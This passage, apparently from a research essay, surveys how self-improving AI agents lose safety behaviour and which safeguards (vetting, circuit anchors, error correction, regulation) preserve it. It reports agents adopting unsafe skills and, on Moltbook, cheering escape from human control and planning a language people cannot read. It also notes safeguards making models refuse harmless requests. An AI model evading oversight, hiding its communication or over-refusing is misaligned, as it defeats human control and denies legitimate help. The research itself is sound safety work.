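Length alone made little difference, and in the household tests, longer instructions made two of the models slightly safer than at the start. The content of the memories therefore matters. To find out why, Zhao and colleagues read cases in which an agent had switched from a safe response to an unsafe one. Most of the memories involved described how to get something done. For example, a note about lighting a stove helps an agent cook dinner, but it also helps the agent carry out a request to start a fire, which it should refuse.

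Some of the increase had a different cause. In 38.9% of the household cases and 9.1% of the web cases examined for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the memory had mainly helped the agent produce output in the right format. The agent could now complete a harmful task that it had previously failed for a technical reason. This still makes the agent more dangerous, but the increase comes from greater competence and doesn't mean that the agent had become more willing to do harm.

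Giving an agent more memories at once made it less safe, even though each memory was harmless. As agents collected more memories, harmful completions rose quickly and then levelled off, and no model returned to its original level. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline. Memories of refusing harmful requests reduced the problem, which supports the explanation that agents copy what their memories show them doing. But agents with these memories also began to refuse harmless requests.

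### Comparing an agent with a frozen copy

It is hard to show that updating caused a decline, because a new test may reveal a weakness that was there all along. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, recommend starting two copies of the same system and preventing one of them from updating. The effect of updating is then

effect = E[*g*(updating copy) − *g*(frozen copy)],

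where *g* is a measure of risk after the same number of steps, such as the share of harmful tasks completed, and E is the average over repeated runs. Both copies need the same outside evaluator. If they also get the same tasks, the comparison isolates the updates. If each copy's actions affect which tasks it gets next, the result includes that influence as well.

Gong and colleagues also separate the risk in the changes a system proposes from the risk that selection adds. Suppose a system makes two equally likely proposals, one leading to harmful actions 10% of the time and the other 30%. The average across proposals is 20%, so a rule that always selects the second adds ten percentage points. Researchers need to save the rejected proposals to measure this added risk. The AFlow experiment reports safety only for the first workflow and the best one, so we can't tell whether the scoring favoured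 riskier workflows or whether most of the candidates had the same weakness.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of reusable skills, comes close to the recommended design. A skill is a saved procedure, such as the steps for setting up a new software project. The team gave agents a sequence of 21 tasks. Nine encouraged something harmful, nine were similar but harmless, and the last three were harmless tasks in a new session. Between tasks, the team deleted everything except the skill library, so earlier tasks could influence later ones only through saved skills. A frozen version did the same 21 tasks without saving skills.

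The full experiment covered 25 such sequences and 21 combinations of agent and learning method. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, and in 15 of them the harm carried over into the new session, where nobody was asking for it any more. An unsafe skill does damage only if the agent later finds and follows it. The same learning method could fail at different stages in different agents. All the agents ran on one language model, MiniMax-M2.7, so these differences came from the software around the model.

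These rates probably overstate the risk in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately exposed the agents to harmful tasks and built the sequences around patterns that had already produced unsafe skills or later harm in a trial. The experiment is better evidence about how harm persists than about how often it starts.

### Checking changes before they spread

Mao and colleagues also built a safeguard called SafeEvolve. When an agent saves a skill, one component looks for unsafe steps and another removes or narrows them but can't add anything. SafeEvolve also tracks what happens when the agent uses each skill and retires skills that lead to harm. In tests on one agent, harmful completions in the new session fell from 21.3% to 4.0%.

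Some of the removed steps were useful, so agents also completed fewer harmless tasks in the new session. A second version tests each repaired skill on harmless tasks before accepting it. It reduced harm by 16.0 percentage points, almost as much as the first version, and kept performance on harmless tasks within 1.3 points of an agent with no safeguard.

*DoppelVet* (2026) reports an experiment on repeated updates, in which each accepted version became the starting point for the next. Over ten generations without special vetting, 47.41% of runs accepted a harmful change, and safety fell at some point in 30.39%. Only 7.76% of runs were still less safe at the end, so most of the declines were temporary, unlike those in the memory experiments.

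Comparative vetting of each update reduced the share of runs that accepted a harmful change to 0.86%, and no run ended up less safe. The system still accepted 89.58% of the available safe updates. Vetting may work less well in other settings. On a standard measure of how well a method separates safe cases from unsafe ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, *DoppelVet* reports 0.970 for one set of test cases but only 0.694 for another, which involved retail tasks.

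### Anchoring part of the model

Checks that inspect saved skills can't be used on weight changes. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) try to keep a small part of a model's internal activity, which they call the safety circuit, unchanged while the rest trains freely.

They find it with *transcoders*, extra networks that break down the activity in a model's layers into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at any time. They gave the model 1,429 harmful prompts and calculated how much each feature contributed to a refusal:

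contribution = (∂ log *P*(refusal) / ∂*f*) × *f*,

where *f* is the activity of the feature and *P*(refusal) is the probability that the model refuses. If a feature has an activity of 2, and each extra unit would raise log *P*(refusal) by 0.3, its contribution is 0.6. The features with the highest average contributions form the safety circuit. They made up between 1.2% and 1.8% of all features.

During self-training, the system regularly compares the activity of these features on a set of reference prompts with their activity in the original model. The training objective becomes

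task score − *λ* × (change in the safety circuit),

where *λ* sets how heavily a change counts against the model. The circuit can still change if the gain in task score is large enough, so the anchor works like a fine and doesn't lock anything in place.

Liu and colleagues first checked that the features affect refusals. When they switched off the circuit in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, the refusal rate fell from 96.2% to 48.7%. Changing the same number of randomly chosen features had no consistent effect. About half of the refusals remained without the circuit, so other parts of the model must also contribute.

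They then trained three small safety-trained models with two self-training methods, including Absolute Zero. The models initially refused at least 96% of harmful requests. After 500 steps without an anchor, their refusal rates fell to about 70–75%. With the anchor, the rates stayed above 95%, and the models improved at their tasks about as much as they did without it. Rewarding safe answers during training also prevented some of the decline, but it reduced the gains on the tasks.

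Two further tests used a larger model and a longer run:

| Test | Refusals without the anchor | Refusals with it | Task score without the anchor | Task score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 500 steps | 69.85% | 98.47% | 64.72% | 64.58% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 5,000 steps | 61.24% | 95.81% | 45.82% | 45.37% |

These are the best results so far for preserving safety behaviour while a model trains itself, but a high *λ* also makes the model refuse harmless requests, which the task scores don't reflect. The paper gives *λ* as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another. When different values were tested on the Llama model, it refused only about 90% of harmful requests at 0.5 and more than 95% at 0.8, but at 0.8 it also refused nearly 18% of harmless ones. If the main results used 0.8, the anchored models may have been much less pleasant to use.

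The paper also proves that if the change in the circuit is at most *ε*, the average refusal rate changes by at most *C*√*ε*, where *C* is a constant that depends on the model. To halve this limit, the change in the circuit has to be four times smaller. But the proof assumes that refusals depend almost entirely on the anchored features, which is hard to reconcile with the refusals that remained when the team switched those features off.

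The tests also covered only one part of safety behaviour, refusing harmful requests, and used direct requests from a single benchmark. They don't show whether an anchored model would notice a phishing website or avoid copying a bad habit from memory.

### Bounded systems can lose safety behaviour too

Most of the systems that became less safe count as bounded under Chen and colleagues' standard, which requires a fixed, external evaluator. Python checked the Absolute Zero models' answers, and AFlow used a fixed set of coding problems. Absolute Zero has more freedom because it chooses its own problems, but it can't change what counts as a correct answer. In these cases the evaluators worked as intended and the systems got better at coding, but the evaluators didn't measure whether the systems still refused harmful requests.

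Poor programming doesn't explain these results well either. The update procedures worked as intended, and a careful reviewer could have approved the three-attempt workflow without seeing a problem. Including safety tests in the score would probably have helped, but those tests would themselves have limited which changes the system could keep.

None of the experiments directly compares bounded systems with open-ended ones, so they don't show that bounded systems lose safety behaviour as fast. They do show that a limit protects only what it covers. SafeEvolve and the circuit anchor did better because each gives the system either an incentive to preserve safety behaviour or a way to reject changes that damage it.

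The size of the effect in today's strongest models is also uncertain, since many of these tests used small or older models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet started safer than the other models on the web tasks and lost fewer percentage points, but it still got worse. The runs were also short. The longest test of the anchor lasted 5,000 training steps, and the model's refusal rate still fell slightly, from 98.65% to 95.81%.

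## Whether limits hold over very long times

A self-modifying system that runs for decades could make millions of changes, far more than any experiment has covered. Suppose each change independently has a 0.001 chance of being harmful and getting accepted anyway. The chance of accepting no harmful change in 1,000 is then 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. For 10,000 changes it is about 1 in 22,000.

The outlook is much better if the risk falls over time. If the *t*-th change has a 0.001/*t*² chance of being harmful and accepted, the risks add up to

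0.001 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = 0.001 × π²/6,

which is less than 0.0017, however many changes the system makes.

| Risk of change number *t* | Chance that 1,000 changes are all safe | Chance that 1,000,000 are all safe | Chance that all are safe forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.37 | Practically 0 | 0 |
| 0.001/*t* | 0.993 | 0.986 | 0 |
| 0.001/*t*² | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| *t*/1,000,000 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |

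With a risk of 0.001/*t*, the system is certain to fail eventually, but it would take more than 10³⁰⁰ changes for the chance of failure to reach one half. Eventual failure can therefore be certain and make no practical difference. In the bottom row, the risk starts a thousand times lower than in the top row but passes 0.001 after the thousandth change and keeps rising. This could happen if a system gets better at finding gaps in its limits.

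Whether a limit holds depends on how many times the system modifies itself, not on how many years pass. A system that modifies itself once a week makes 1,000 changes in about 19 years, while one that does so every minute makes them in about 17 hours.

### What could make the risk fall

Designers can make one part of the risk fall with each change by enlarging the test. Suppose the statistical rule described earlier is used with one candidate per round and a margin of 0.05. If the test grows from about 5,500 tasks for the first change to 16,600 for the thousandth and 27,600 for the millionth, the chance of mistaking luck for improvement at change number *t* falls as 0.001/*t*².

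Larger tests don't help with harms that the evaluator can't recognise. If one change in a million causes such a harm, a million changes have a 63% chance of including at least one harmful change. People could lower this risk over time by finding and closing gaps in the evaluator faster than the system runs into new ones. They could also permit fewer or smaller changes as time goes on, but that would make the system less open-ended.

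The 0.37 also depends on the changes being independent. Suppose instead that all the risk comes from one hidden flaw in the evaluator, which has a 0.001 chance of existing and would let every harmful change through. The chance that 1,000 changes are all safe is then at least 0.999. Nobody knows which assumption is more accurate for real systems, so a calculation like this is useful for identifying what a safety claim has to assume, but not for predicting when a system will fail.

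It also treats every harmful change as final. If people have a 10% chance of finding and undoing the harm after each later change, a system with a constant 0.1% risk of harm per change spends only about 1% of its time in a harmful state. Over very long periods, the most important harms are therefore those that nobody can undo and those that stop people from undoing anything.

### The argument that safety must decline

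*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses information theory to argue that no society of AI agents can evolve continuously, in complete isolation from human feedback, without its safety declining at some point.

They represent the human standard of safety as a probability distribution, *π*\*, which gives the share that each possible output would have if the agents met the standard. *P*ₜ is the distribution of outputs that the agents learn from in round *t*. The gap between the two is

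*D* = Σ *π*\*(*z*) × log(*π*\*(*z*) / *P*ₜ(*z*)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs *z*. Suppose the standard calls for refusing a certain request 99% of the time. If the agents do so 99% of the time, *D* is 0. If they refuse only half the time, it is about 0.64, using natural logarithms.

In each round, the agents generate a sample of text, possibly filter it by their own criteria, and then train on what is left. Nobody tells them anything new about the standard. This gives a *Markov chain*, a sequence in which each stage depends on the past only through the stage just before it:

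*π*\* → *Θ*₀ → data → *Θ*₁ → data → *Θ*₂ → …

*Θ*ₜ is the state of all the agents after round *t*. People trained the first agents, so the human standard influenced *Θ*₀. It affects later versions only through earlier ones.

The *data processing inequality*, a standard theorem, applies to any such chain:

I(*π*\*; *Θ*ₜ₊₁) ≤ I(*π*\*; *Θ*ₜ),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. Processing data can't add information about its source. For example, suppose people might hold any one of eight equally likely safety rules, and the first agents know which one. They have three bits of information about it. If training erases one bit, two rules remain possible, and the agents can't work out which is right without asking someone.

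Wang and colleagues also argue that the agents forget rare safe behaviours. Suppose one output in 10,000 shows such a behaviour, and each round of training uses a sample of 10,000 outputs. The chance that a sample contains no examples of it is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. When that happens, training does nothing to maintain the behaviour. Wang and colleagues assume that the behaviour becomes less likely on average whenever the sample contains nothing similar, so it fades over many rounds and *D* grows.

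### Less information does not have to mean less safety

The inequality allows the information to stay the same forever, because it says "less than or equal to" rather than "less than". If the agents copy their three bits exactly in every round, they still have three bits after a million rounds. The inequality also limits only the information in the agents' state about the standard, not how they behave. If their state already encodes a rule but they follow it only half the time, they could train each other to follow it every time, which would make them safer without any new information.

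The decline must therefore come from the assumption about forgetting, which is reasonable for some kinds of training. If the agents reproduced the frequencies in each sample exactly, a behaviour's frequency would not change on average, but rare behaviours would tend to die out by chance. A behaviour that starts at 1 in 10,000 would have a 99.99% chance of eventually disappearing. By the same reasoning, a safe response that the agents already give 99% of the time would have a 99% chance of eventually becoming the only response.

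Even with the assumption, the formal result is weaker than the paper's claim of impossibility. It applies once some safe behaviours have become rare, and even then isolated self-evolution only "typically" moves towards worse safety. Any narrowing of the range of safe outputs also counts as a decline, so agents that came to answer every request with the same polite refusal would score worse and worse on *D*, although they would be useless rather than dangerous.

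A rule outside the updating loop avoids this forgetting. Training never changes the short program described earlier that keeps a boiler's pressure at or below 10 bar, so the program works equally well after a million rounds. A system that includes it is still isolated in the sense of the theorem, because the program contains only what people put into it at the start. Two of the remedies that Wang and colleagues suggest are similar: using an external checker that applies fixed rules to the training data, and regularly comparing the agents with a saved version and resetting them if they have drifted too far.

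The theorem is therefore better evidence for keeping part of a system fixed than for the view that every limit must fail. It also shows that a fixed part can't answer every new question. If the agents invent a new chemical process, the boiler program contains nothing about whether people would object to it. Unless the answer follows from what the system already has, it must come from outside. Yampolskiy suggests that a system could improve itself up to a set level, then pause and wait for further instructions, which would give people regular chances to supply such answers. He leaves open whether recursive self-improvement can work in isolation.

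### What the Moltbook evidence adds

Wang and colleagues looked for signs of decline on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. One agent invented a religion called Crustafarianism, and others joined and wrote doctrines. In other threads, agents cheered on a call to "break the shackles" of human control, added details to a plan for destroying civilisation, and discussed replacing English with a language of 256 symbols that people would find hard to read.

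These examples show that agents can encourage each other instead of correcting each other, but they don't test the theorem. People set up the agents and could tell them what to post, so Moltbook wasn't isolated. The examples were also selected, with no data on how common they were or whether they became more common. An invented religion about lobsters may also be role play.

The team's own experiment is closer to the theory. They ran two small societies of agents on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, for 20 rounds. In one, one agent wrote questions, another answered them, and the two trained each other. In the other, agents discussed topics and saved summaries in memory. After each round, the researchers sent 50 harmful requests with added text designed to break down refusals, and rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful).

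In the society that retrained its weights, the average rating rose from 3.6 to 4.1, and the agents became worse at picking true answers to questions that people often get wrong. In the society with memory, resistance to the harmful requests declined more slowly, but truthfulness declined faster.

The agents were giving quite harmful answers at the start, and 20 rounds can't show what happens in the long run. The experiment also had no comparison group that received outside feedback, so it can't show that isolation caused the decline. Other causes seem possible, because the models in the earlier Absolute Zero experiments became less safe even though an outside program checked their answers. Outside feedback probably helps only if it is about safety.

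### The argument that values could last for millions of years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reach almost the opposite conclusion in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). They argue that advanced AI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values, and institutions that competently pursue them, for millions or even trillions of years. Earlier institutions couldn't do this because their members died and their successors interpreted the founding documents differently. But AI systems are digital, so an institution could store exact copies of them in many places and repair any copy that changed.

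The repair step is a form of *error correction*. Suppose a system keeps three copies of its rules and compares them once a day. Each copy has an independent chance *p* of one in a million of becoming corrupted between two checks. If one copy differs from the other two, the system overwrites it with the majority version. The majority can be wrong only if at least two copies fail in the same interval, which has a probability of

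3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹²,

or about 3 in a trillion.

| Copies | Chance of a wrong majority per check | Average time until it happens, with daily checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 2,700 years |
| 3 | About 3 × 10⁻¹² | 900 million years |
| 5 | About 1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 270 trillion years |

With a fixed number of copies, the risk per check is constant, so failure is still certain eventually. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, calculate that the number of copies only has to grow with the logarithm of time to avoid this. In their model, accidents destroy copies outright, so a single survivor is enough to restore the rest. If each copy has a chance *μ* of being destroyed in a given period, all *N* copies are lost with probability *μ*ᴺ.

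For example, if *μ* = 0.1 and the system starts with three copies and adds two more every time its age grows tenfold, the risk in period *t* is about 0.001/*t*², the same as in the opening example. The total risk over all periods then stays below 0.0017. The system needs nine copies in period 1,000 and 15 in period 1,000,000. If it adds only one copy for each tenfold increase, the risk is about 0.001/*t*, which leaves no chance of lasting forever.

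### When all the copies fail together

These figures depend on the copies failing independently. Suppose a single event also has a one-in-a-billion chance per day of corrupting every copy at once. Three copies then last about 2.7 million years on average instead of 900 million, and adding more copies makes almost no difference. Sandberg and Armstrong expect such shared causes to be the main danger in practice. Extra copies are still useful when only some of them fail together. If five of ten copies sit in one data centre and always survive or fail together, the ten are as good as six independent ones.

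The system that maintains the copies can be a shared cause of failure. A faulty repair program might treat the good version as damaged and overwrite every copy with the error. Sandberg and Armstrong suggest using several independent repair systems and a further system that replaces faulty ones. This reduces the risk from faulty repair systems but does not protect against a disaster that reaches everything.

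Error correction is also designed for accidental changes. An engineer with the right password, or an AI system that has found a way around the permissions, could deliberately change all the copies, and the repair program would then protect the new version. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a well-designed institution would be stable against everything except a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by intelligent opponents. A system that keeps looking for better versions of itself might itself produce such an opponent.

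### Machines that copy themselves but can't evolve

Engineers who study self-replicating machines have considered a similar problem for decades. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) argue that a machine that builds copies of itself need not evolve the way Tierra's organisms did. Natural selection requires inherited differences, and a factory machine can multiply without them.

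They suggest several ways to prevent such differences. A machine should follow an exact blueprint rather than a recipe for growth, because changing one early step in a recipe can alter the whole result. Machines shouldn't exchange instructions with each other, as bacteria exchange DNA. The design should also be brittle, so that a small change breaks the machine instead of producing a slightly different one that works. Ray designed Tierra's language with the opposite aim, so that programs could still work after small changes.

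Freitas and Merkle also describe a checksum, a number calculated from the blueprint. Before building a copy, the machine recalculates the number and stops if it doesn't match. With a 64-bit checksum, a random error has roughly a 1 in 2 × 10¹⁹ chance of going unnoticed. Someone who changes the blueprint on purpose can calculate a new checksum, so detecting deliberate changes requires a stronger check, such as a digital signature made with a key that the machine doesn't have.

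Accurate copying matters even if no mutant ever does better than the original. If a machine copies a blueprint of a million bits with a one-in-a-million chance of error per bit, only about 37% of the copies are perfect. If each machine builds two copies before it wears out, it leaves on average 0.74 perfect successors, and after ten generations the number of perfect machines falls to about 5% of what it was at the start. If the machine first reconstructs each bit from three stored versions, the chance of error drops to 3 × 10⁻¹² per bit, and about 99.9997% of the copies are perfect.

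However, an exact blueprint doesn't guarantee an exact copy. Freitas and Merkle discuss a robot arm with a construction error that makes it build other arms with the same error. The defect passes from generation to generation although the blueprint never changes. Similarly, an AI agent's code might pass every check while a bad habit spreads through its saved notes, or through text that one model writes and the next one learns from. The check therefore has to cover everything that one version passes on to the next.

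Designers might also limit the number of generations. Human cells have such a limit. Their telomeres, the ends of their chromosomes, get shorter with each division, and the cell stops dividing after roughly 50 divisions. But Ellery (2022) points out in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* that counters like this are vulnerable to runaway growth. Cancer cells often rebuild their telomeres, which keeps resetting the count. A counter on a self-copying program has the same weakness if the program can write to it.

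Ellery has also considered controlling replicators by withholding a material they need but can't make. This could work for machines on the Moon, but a probe in another star system would be out of reach, and he considers only error correction suitable there. In the 1980s, Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that no intelligent species would be irresponsible enough to release self-replicating probes into the galaxy.

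### Fewer steps between the original and the copy

Drift depends on the number of copying steps as well as their accuracy. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how a civilisation could send self-replicating probes to every galaxy within reach. In most earlier plans, probes hop from star to star and build new probes at each stop, which takes many generations. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that such a process would favour colonists who expand fast and use up everything on the way. In the newer plan, the civilisation launches probes straight at distant galaxies, so as few as two steps of colonisation separate the original from its furthest descendants, which leaves much less room for drift.

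The paper is mainly about energy and travel times, and it largely assumes that copying is reliable. It says, without showing how, that a single decision-maker could set the probes' programming and that this programming "could remain unchangeable". But the point about steps holds for any kind of copying. If each step has a 99% chance of preserving a rule, the rule has a 98% chance of surviving two steps and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

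An AI developer can install safety rules in every new version from the same master copy. If each version passed the rules to the next instead, 1,000 updates would make a chain of 1,000 copies. Using a master copy doesn't work for whatever the system is trying to improve, since each version has to build on the one before. Error correction and designs that can't evolve are therefore good ways to preserve the fixed part of a self-modifying system, but they offer little protection for the part that changes, because they are meant to prevent change.

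### The same words with a different effect

A rule can stop working even if its wording never changes. Suppose a company's AI system has an unchangeable rule against storing customers' names. Years later, a new version learns to recognise people from their writing style, so it can identify every customer without storing any names. The rule no longer protects anyone's privacy, even though error correction has preserved its exact wording.

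Changes in the world can have the same result. A pressure limit of 10 bar that is safe for a new boiler may be dangerous for one that has rusted for 30 years. A rule can also become too strict. If a system has to ask a person before it spends more than $1,000, and prices rise by 3% a year, after a century it has to ask about any purchase above roughly $52 in today's money.

A rule's text can be far more likely to survive than its effect. Suppose there is a 5% chance each decade that some development makes the rule ineffective. The rule then has about a 60% chance of still working after a century, no matter how many copies of it the system stores.

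Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have an answer to part of this. Along with its documents, an institution could store an AI system that understands the intention behind the rules. Whenever a new situation came up, it could start a fresh copy and ask how the rules apply. Each copy would begin from the same state, so its values couldn't drift between consultations. In the privacy example, the stored system might well conclude that recognising people by their style defeats the purpose of the rule.

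Storing a system along with the text is much better than preserving the text alone, but the stored system has to understand the situation. A system from today might need a long explanation of technology developed 500 years from now, and that explanation would probably come from the newer systems it is supposed to judge. They could mislead it, or it might fail to understand. If it keeps learning until it understands, its values may change as it learns. The plan would be simplest for an AI whose goals are in a separate file that learning never alters, but today's agents usually have no such file.

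### Competition between systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks considers how a population of AI systems changes over time, rather than whether one system keeps its limits. He argues that natural selection will act on this population because systems vary, new ones keep features of earlier ones, and some spread more than others. Companies and armed forces compete, and those that give their systems more freedom may gain an advantage. Over time, this would favour systems that pursue their own spread and influence at people's expense.

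Selection of this kind can make limits less common in a population even if no system ever loses its own. Suppose 10% of the agents in an industry have no limit on what they may do without approval, and the other 90% always keep theirs. If the ratio of unlimited to limited agents grows by 20% a year because unlimited agents finish work sooner, they will make up half the total after about 12 years. Error correction wouldn't help, since every agent is still an exact copy of its original.

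Hendrycks's argument holds only if removing limits is an advantage. People decide which systems to buy and copy, and they may prefer those that don't leak data or empty bank accounts. Dog breeders have used selection for centuries to produce animals that are safer to live with than wolves. But buyers can select only for what they notice. If an agent without limits saves money every week and causes a disaster once in 20 years, most buyers will see only the savings, and some of the damage may fall on people who didn't buy the agent.

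Limits can also persist in the population if every agent is required to have them, or if the disadvantages of having none outweigh the advantages. In the example, a yearly penalty that removed the 20% advantage would stop the agents without limits from spreading. Hendrycks recommends work on the motives of AI systems, restrictions on what they can do, and institutions that reward cooperation. All of these measures require someone with influence over the competitors as a group.

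Total control would be the most reliable way to prevent competition, but also the riskiest. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine a civilisation that places "police probes" throughout the universe to stop anyone else from expanding. With enough backups, the probes might remain indefinitely. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman likewise think a dominant institution could last because it would face no serious rivals. Whether its survival would be good depends entirely on what it enforces.

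### Limits that preserve mistakes

The methods that would preserve good values for a million years would preserve a dictator's values or an honest mistake equally well. Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren then discovered a bacterium that causes many ulcers, and antibiotics became a standard treatment. A medical AI built in 1975 might have had an unchangeable rule against treating ulcers with antibiotics, which would have looked like a sensible precaution. Error correction would have kept the rule intact ever since.

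Allowing amendments solves this problem but also lets people replace good rules with bad ones. Suppose a rule has a 20% chance of being mistaken when people adopt it. If nobody can change it, it has an 80% chance of being right forever. Now suppose people review it every ten years, and each review corrects a mistaken rule 30% of the time and spoils a good one 1% of the time. In the long run, the rule is right about 97% of the time (0.30 / (0.30 + 0.01)). If reviews spoil a good rule 10% of the time, the figure falls to 75%, which is worse than the 80% for a rule nobody can change.

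Whether a limit should be permanent depends on how likely it is to be wrong and how trustworthy its human reviewers are. A rule against helping to build biological weapons is unlikely to turn out to be a mistake, and weakening it even once could be disastrous, so there is a strong case for making it very hard to change. Rules about medical treatment, privacy or spending will probably need revision within a few years.

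If people may amend the rules, the amendment procedure is the part that has to last. Designers can apply the idea behind the three copies to the people in charge. Suppose any amendment needs the approval of three out of five keyholders, and each has an independent 5% chance of being fooled into approving a bad one. The chance that a bad amendment passes is then about 1 in 860. If all five rely on the same report, so that either all of them are fooled or none are, the chance goes back up to 5%. The keyholders therefore need separate sources of information, including some that the system can't influence.

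## Limits in law and in AI laboratories, and what they cost

US rules for medical devices already include an amendment procedure. A maker generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. AI software may improve every time its maker retrains it, so applying each time would be slow. The FDA lets the maker submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without applying again. The maker generally has to apply again to change the plan itself.

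### What goes into a plan

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. The first describes a limited number of specific changes, each of which the maker can test. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the result against pass marks fixed in advance, and delivering the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. The FDA kept this structure when it reissued the guidance in August 2025.

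The protocol is an acceptance rule, and the plan is one of the fixed parts, since neither the software nor its maker can rewrite it alone. The FDA also recommends keeping test data away from the people and programs that train the model, and comparing each new version with both the original device and the version before it. Comparing with the original guards against the drift described earlier, in which small losses add up because each one passes the test.

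A plan can let the software install changes automatically. The FDA says that it will consider such plans but that they add complexity. It suggests that makers define boundaries for the automatic updates.

### One update that fits and one that does not

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a program that examines chest X-rays of hospital patients with feeding tubes. If a tube seems misplaced, the program marks the image so that a radiologist can look at it sooner. The maker's plan lists two changes: retraining the model to catch more misplaced tubes, and making it work with more X-ray machines.

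The maker collects new images, retrains the model and tests it as the protocol requires. The new version meets the plan's target for catching more misplaced tubes and works equally well on the new machines. The maker updates the label and releases the new version without submitting another application.

Next, the maker uses the same images to train the model to spot pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but the maker needs a new application because the plan doesn't mention pneumothorax. The application matters because the FDA has not reviewed how the maker tested the new function, or what happens to patients with misplaced tubes when other urgent images join the same queue.

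A maker must also file a new application if it makes a listed change but departs from the protocol. This happens in another example, where a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan.

### Systems that keep learning under EU law

The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption. The Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and providers must show in a *conformity assessment* that their systems meet them. Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Changes to a system that continues to learn in use don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the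 Act's explanatory text, adds that the first assessment must have covered these changes.

This gives providers a reason to describe future changes broadly. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the regulation research centre CERRE, points out that the scope of the first assessment determines how much reassessment is needed later. For example, a recruitment tool that retrains on each year's applications may gradually treat some groups of applicants differently. Whether that requires a new assessment may depend on how the provider worded the original documents.

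Providers don't have to meet the high-risk requirements yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by those dates will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

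The Act also leaves out much of the work where self-improvement is most likely to happen. The amended text, as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. A company can therefore let an experimental agent rewrite itself for months without a conformity assessment. Companies' own risk procedures do cover some internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet EU and Californian rules, covers the company's released models and, in some cases, internal models that might get around human oversight.

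### When nobody can list the changes

A change control plan works because the maker knows roughly what it wants to improve. The FDA wants each change to be specific and linked to its own test. The Darwin Gödel Machine's designers didn't know in advance that an agent would improve by learning to replace part of a file. A plan listing "any edit to the agent's code" would have covered that change, but it would not have told a regulator what to test.

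Unexpected abilities are a particular problem. In another of the FDA's examples, a maker retrains software that warns hospital staff when a patient becomes unstable, and the new version turns out to predict instability before it begins. This could be very useful, but the maker can't advertise it without a new application, because the plan has no method for testing predictions. Such discoveries are an occasional complication for medical devices, but open-ended systems are meant to produce new abilities. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 new agents in about two weeks. A regulator that took 90 days to review each one in turn would need almost 20 years.

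Designers could instead list what must remain true, whatever the system changes. The FDA's guidance comes close to this in an example about software that highlights possible cancers during imaging. The maker may make the software faster as long as its accuracy stays at or above a set level. The boiler controller described earlier could rewrite itself in any way that kept the pressure at or below 10 bar.

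This approach can cover changes that nobody has thought of, but people still have to list the harms, which is feasible for a boiler but much harder for a general assistant. CERRE notes that general-purpose systems usually have no initial assessment that defines their purpose, which leaves no baseline for judging a modification. An agent might also start doing high-risk work that nobody assigned to it, such as comparing job applicants while it organises a company's files.

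Even a listed change can cause harm elsewhere. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of an operation, a second uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The maker of the first system recalibrates it, as its plan allows, and its estimates become more accurate for elderly patients. But the other two were tested with the old estimates, so the alarm system may get worse although nobody has changed it. An agent that rewrites several connected tools could cause the same problem within a single program.

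Much of the FDA's method could still apply to an open-ended system, including separate test data, comparison with the original, and outside approval for changes to the rules. But the list of permitted changes could not apply, so reviewers would need something else to approve, such as a version's release or its access to other computers.

### What the laboratories do

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes different safeguards for research, use by staff and public release. The company requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next, rather than approving every change. During research, it keeps models in isolated environments without live internet access. A central system can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

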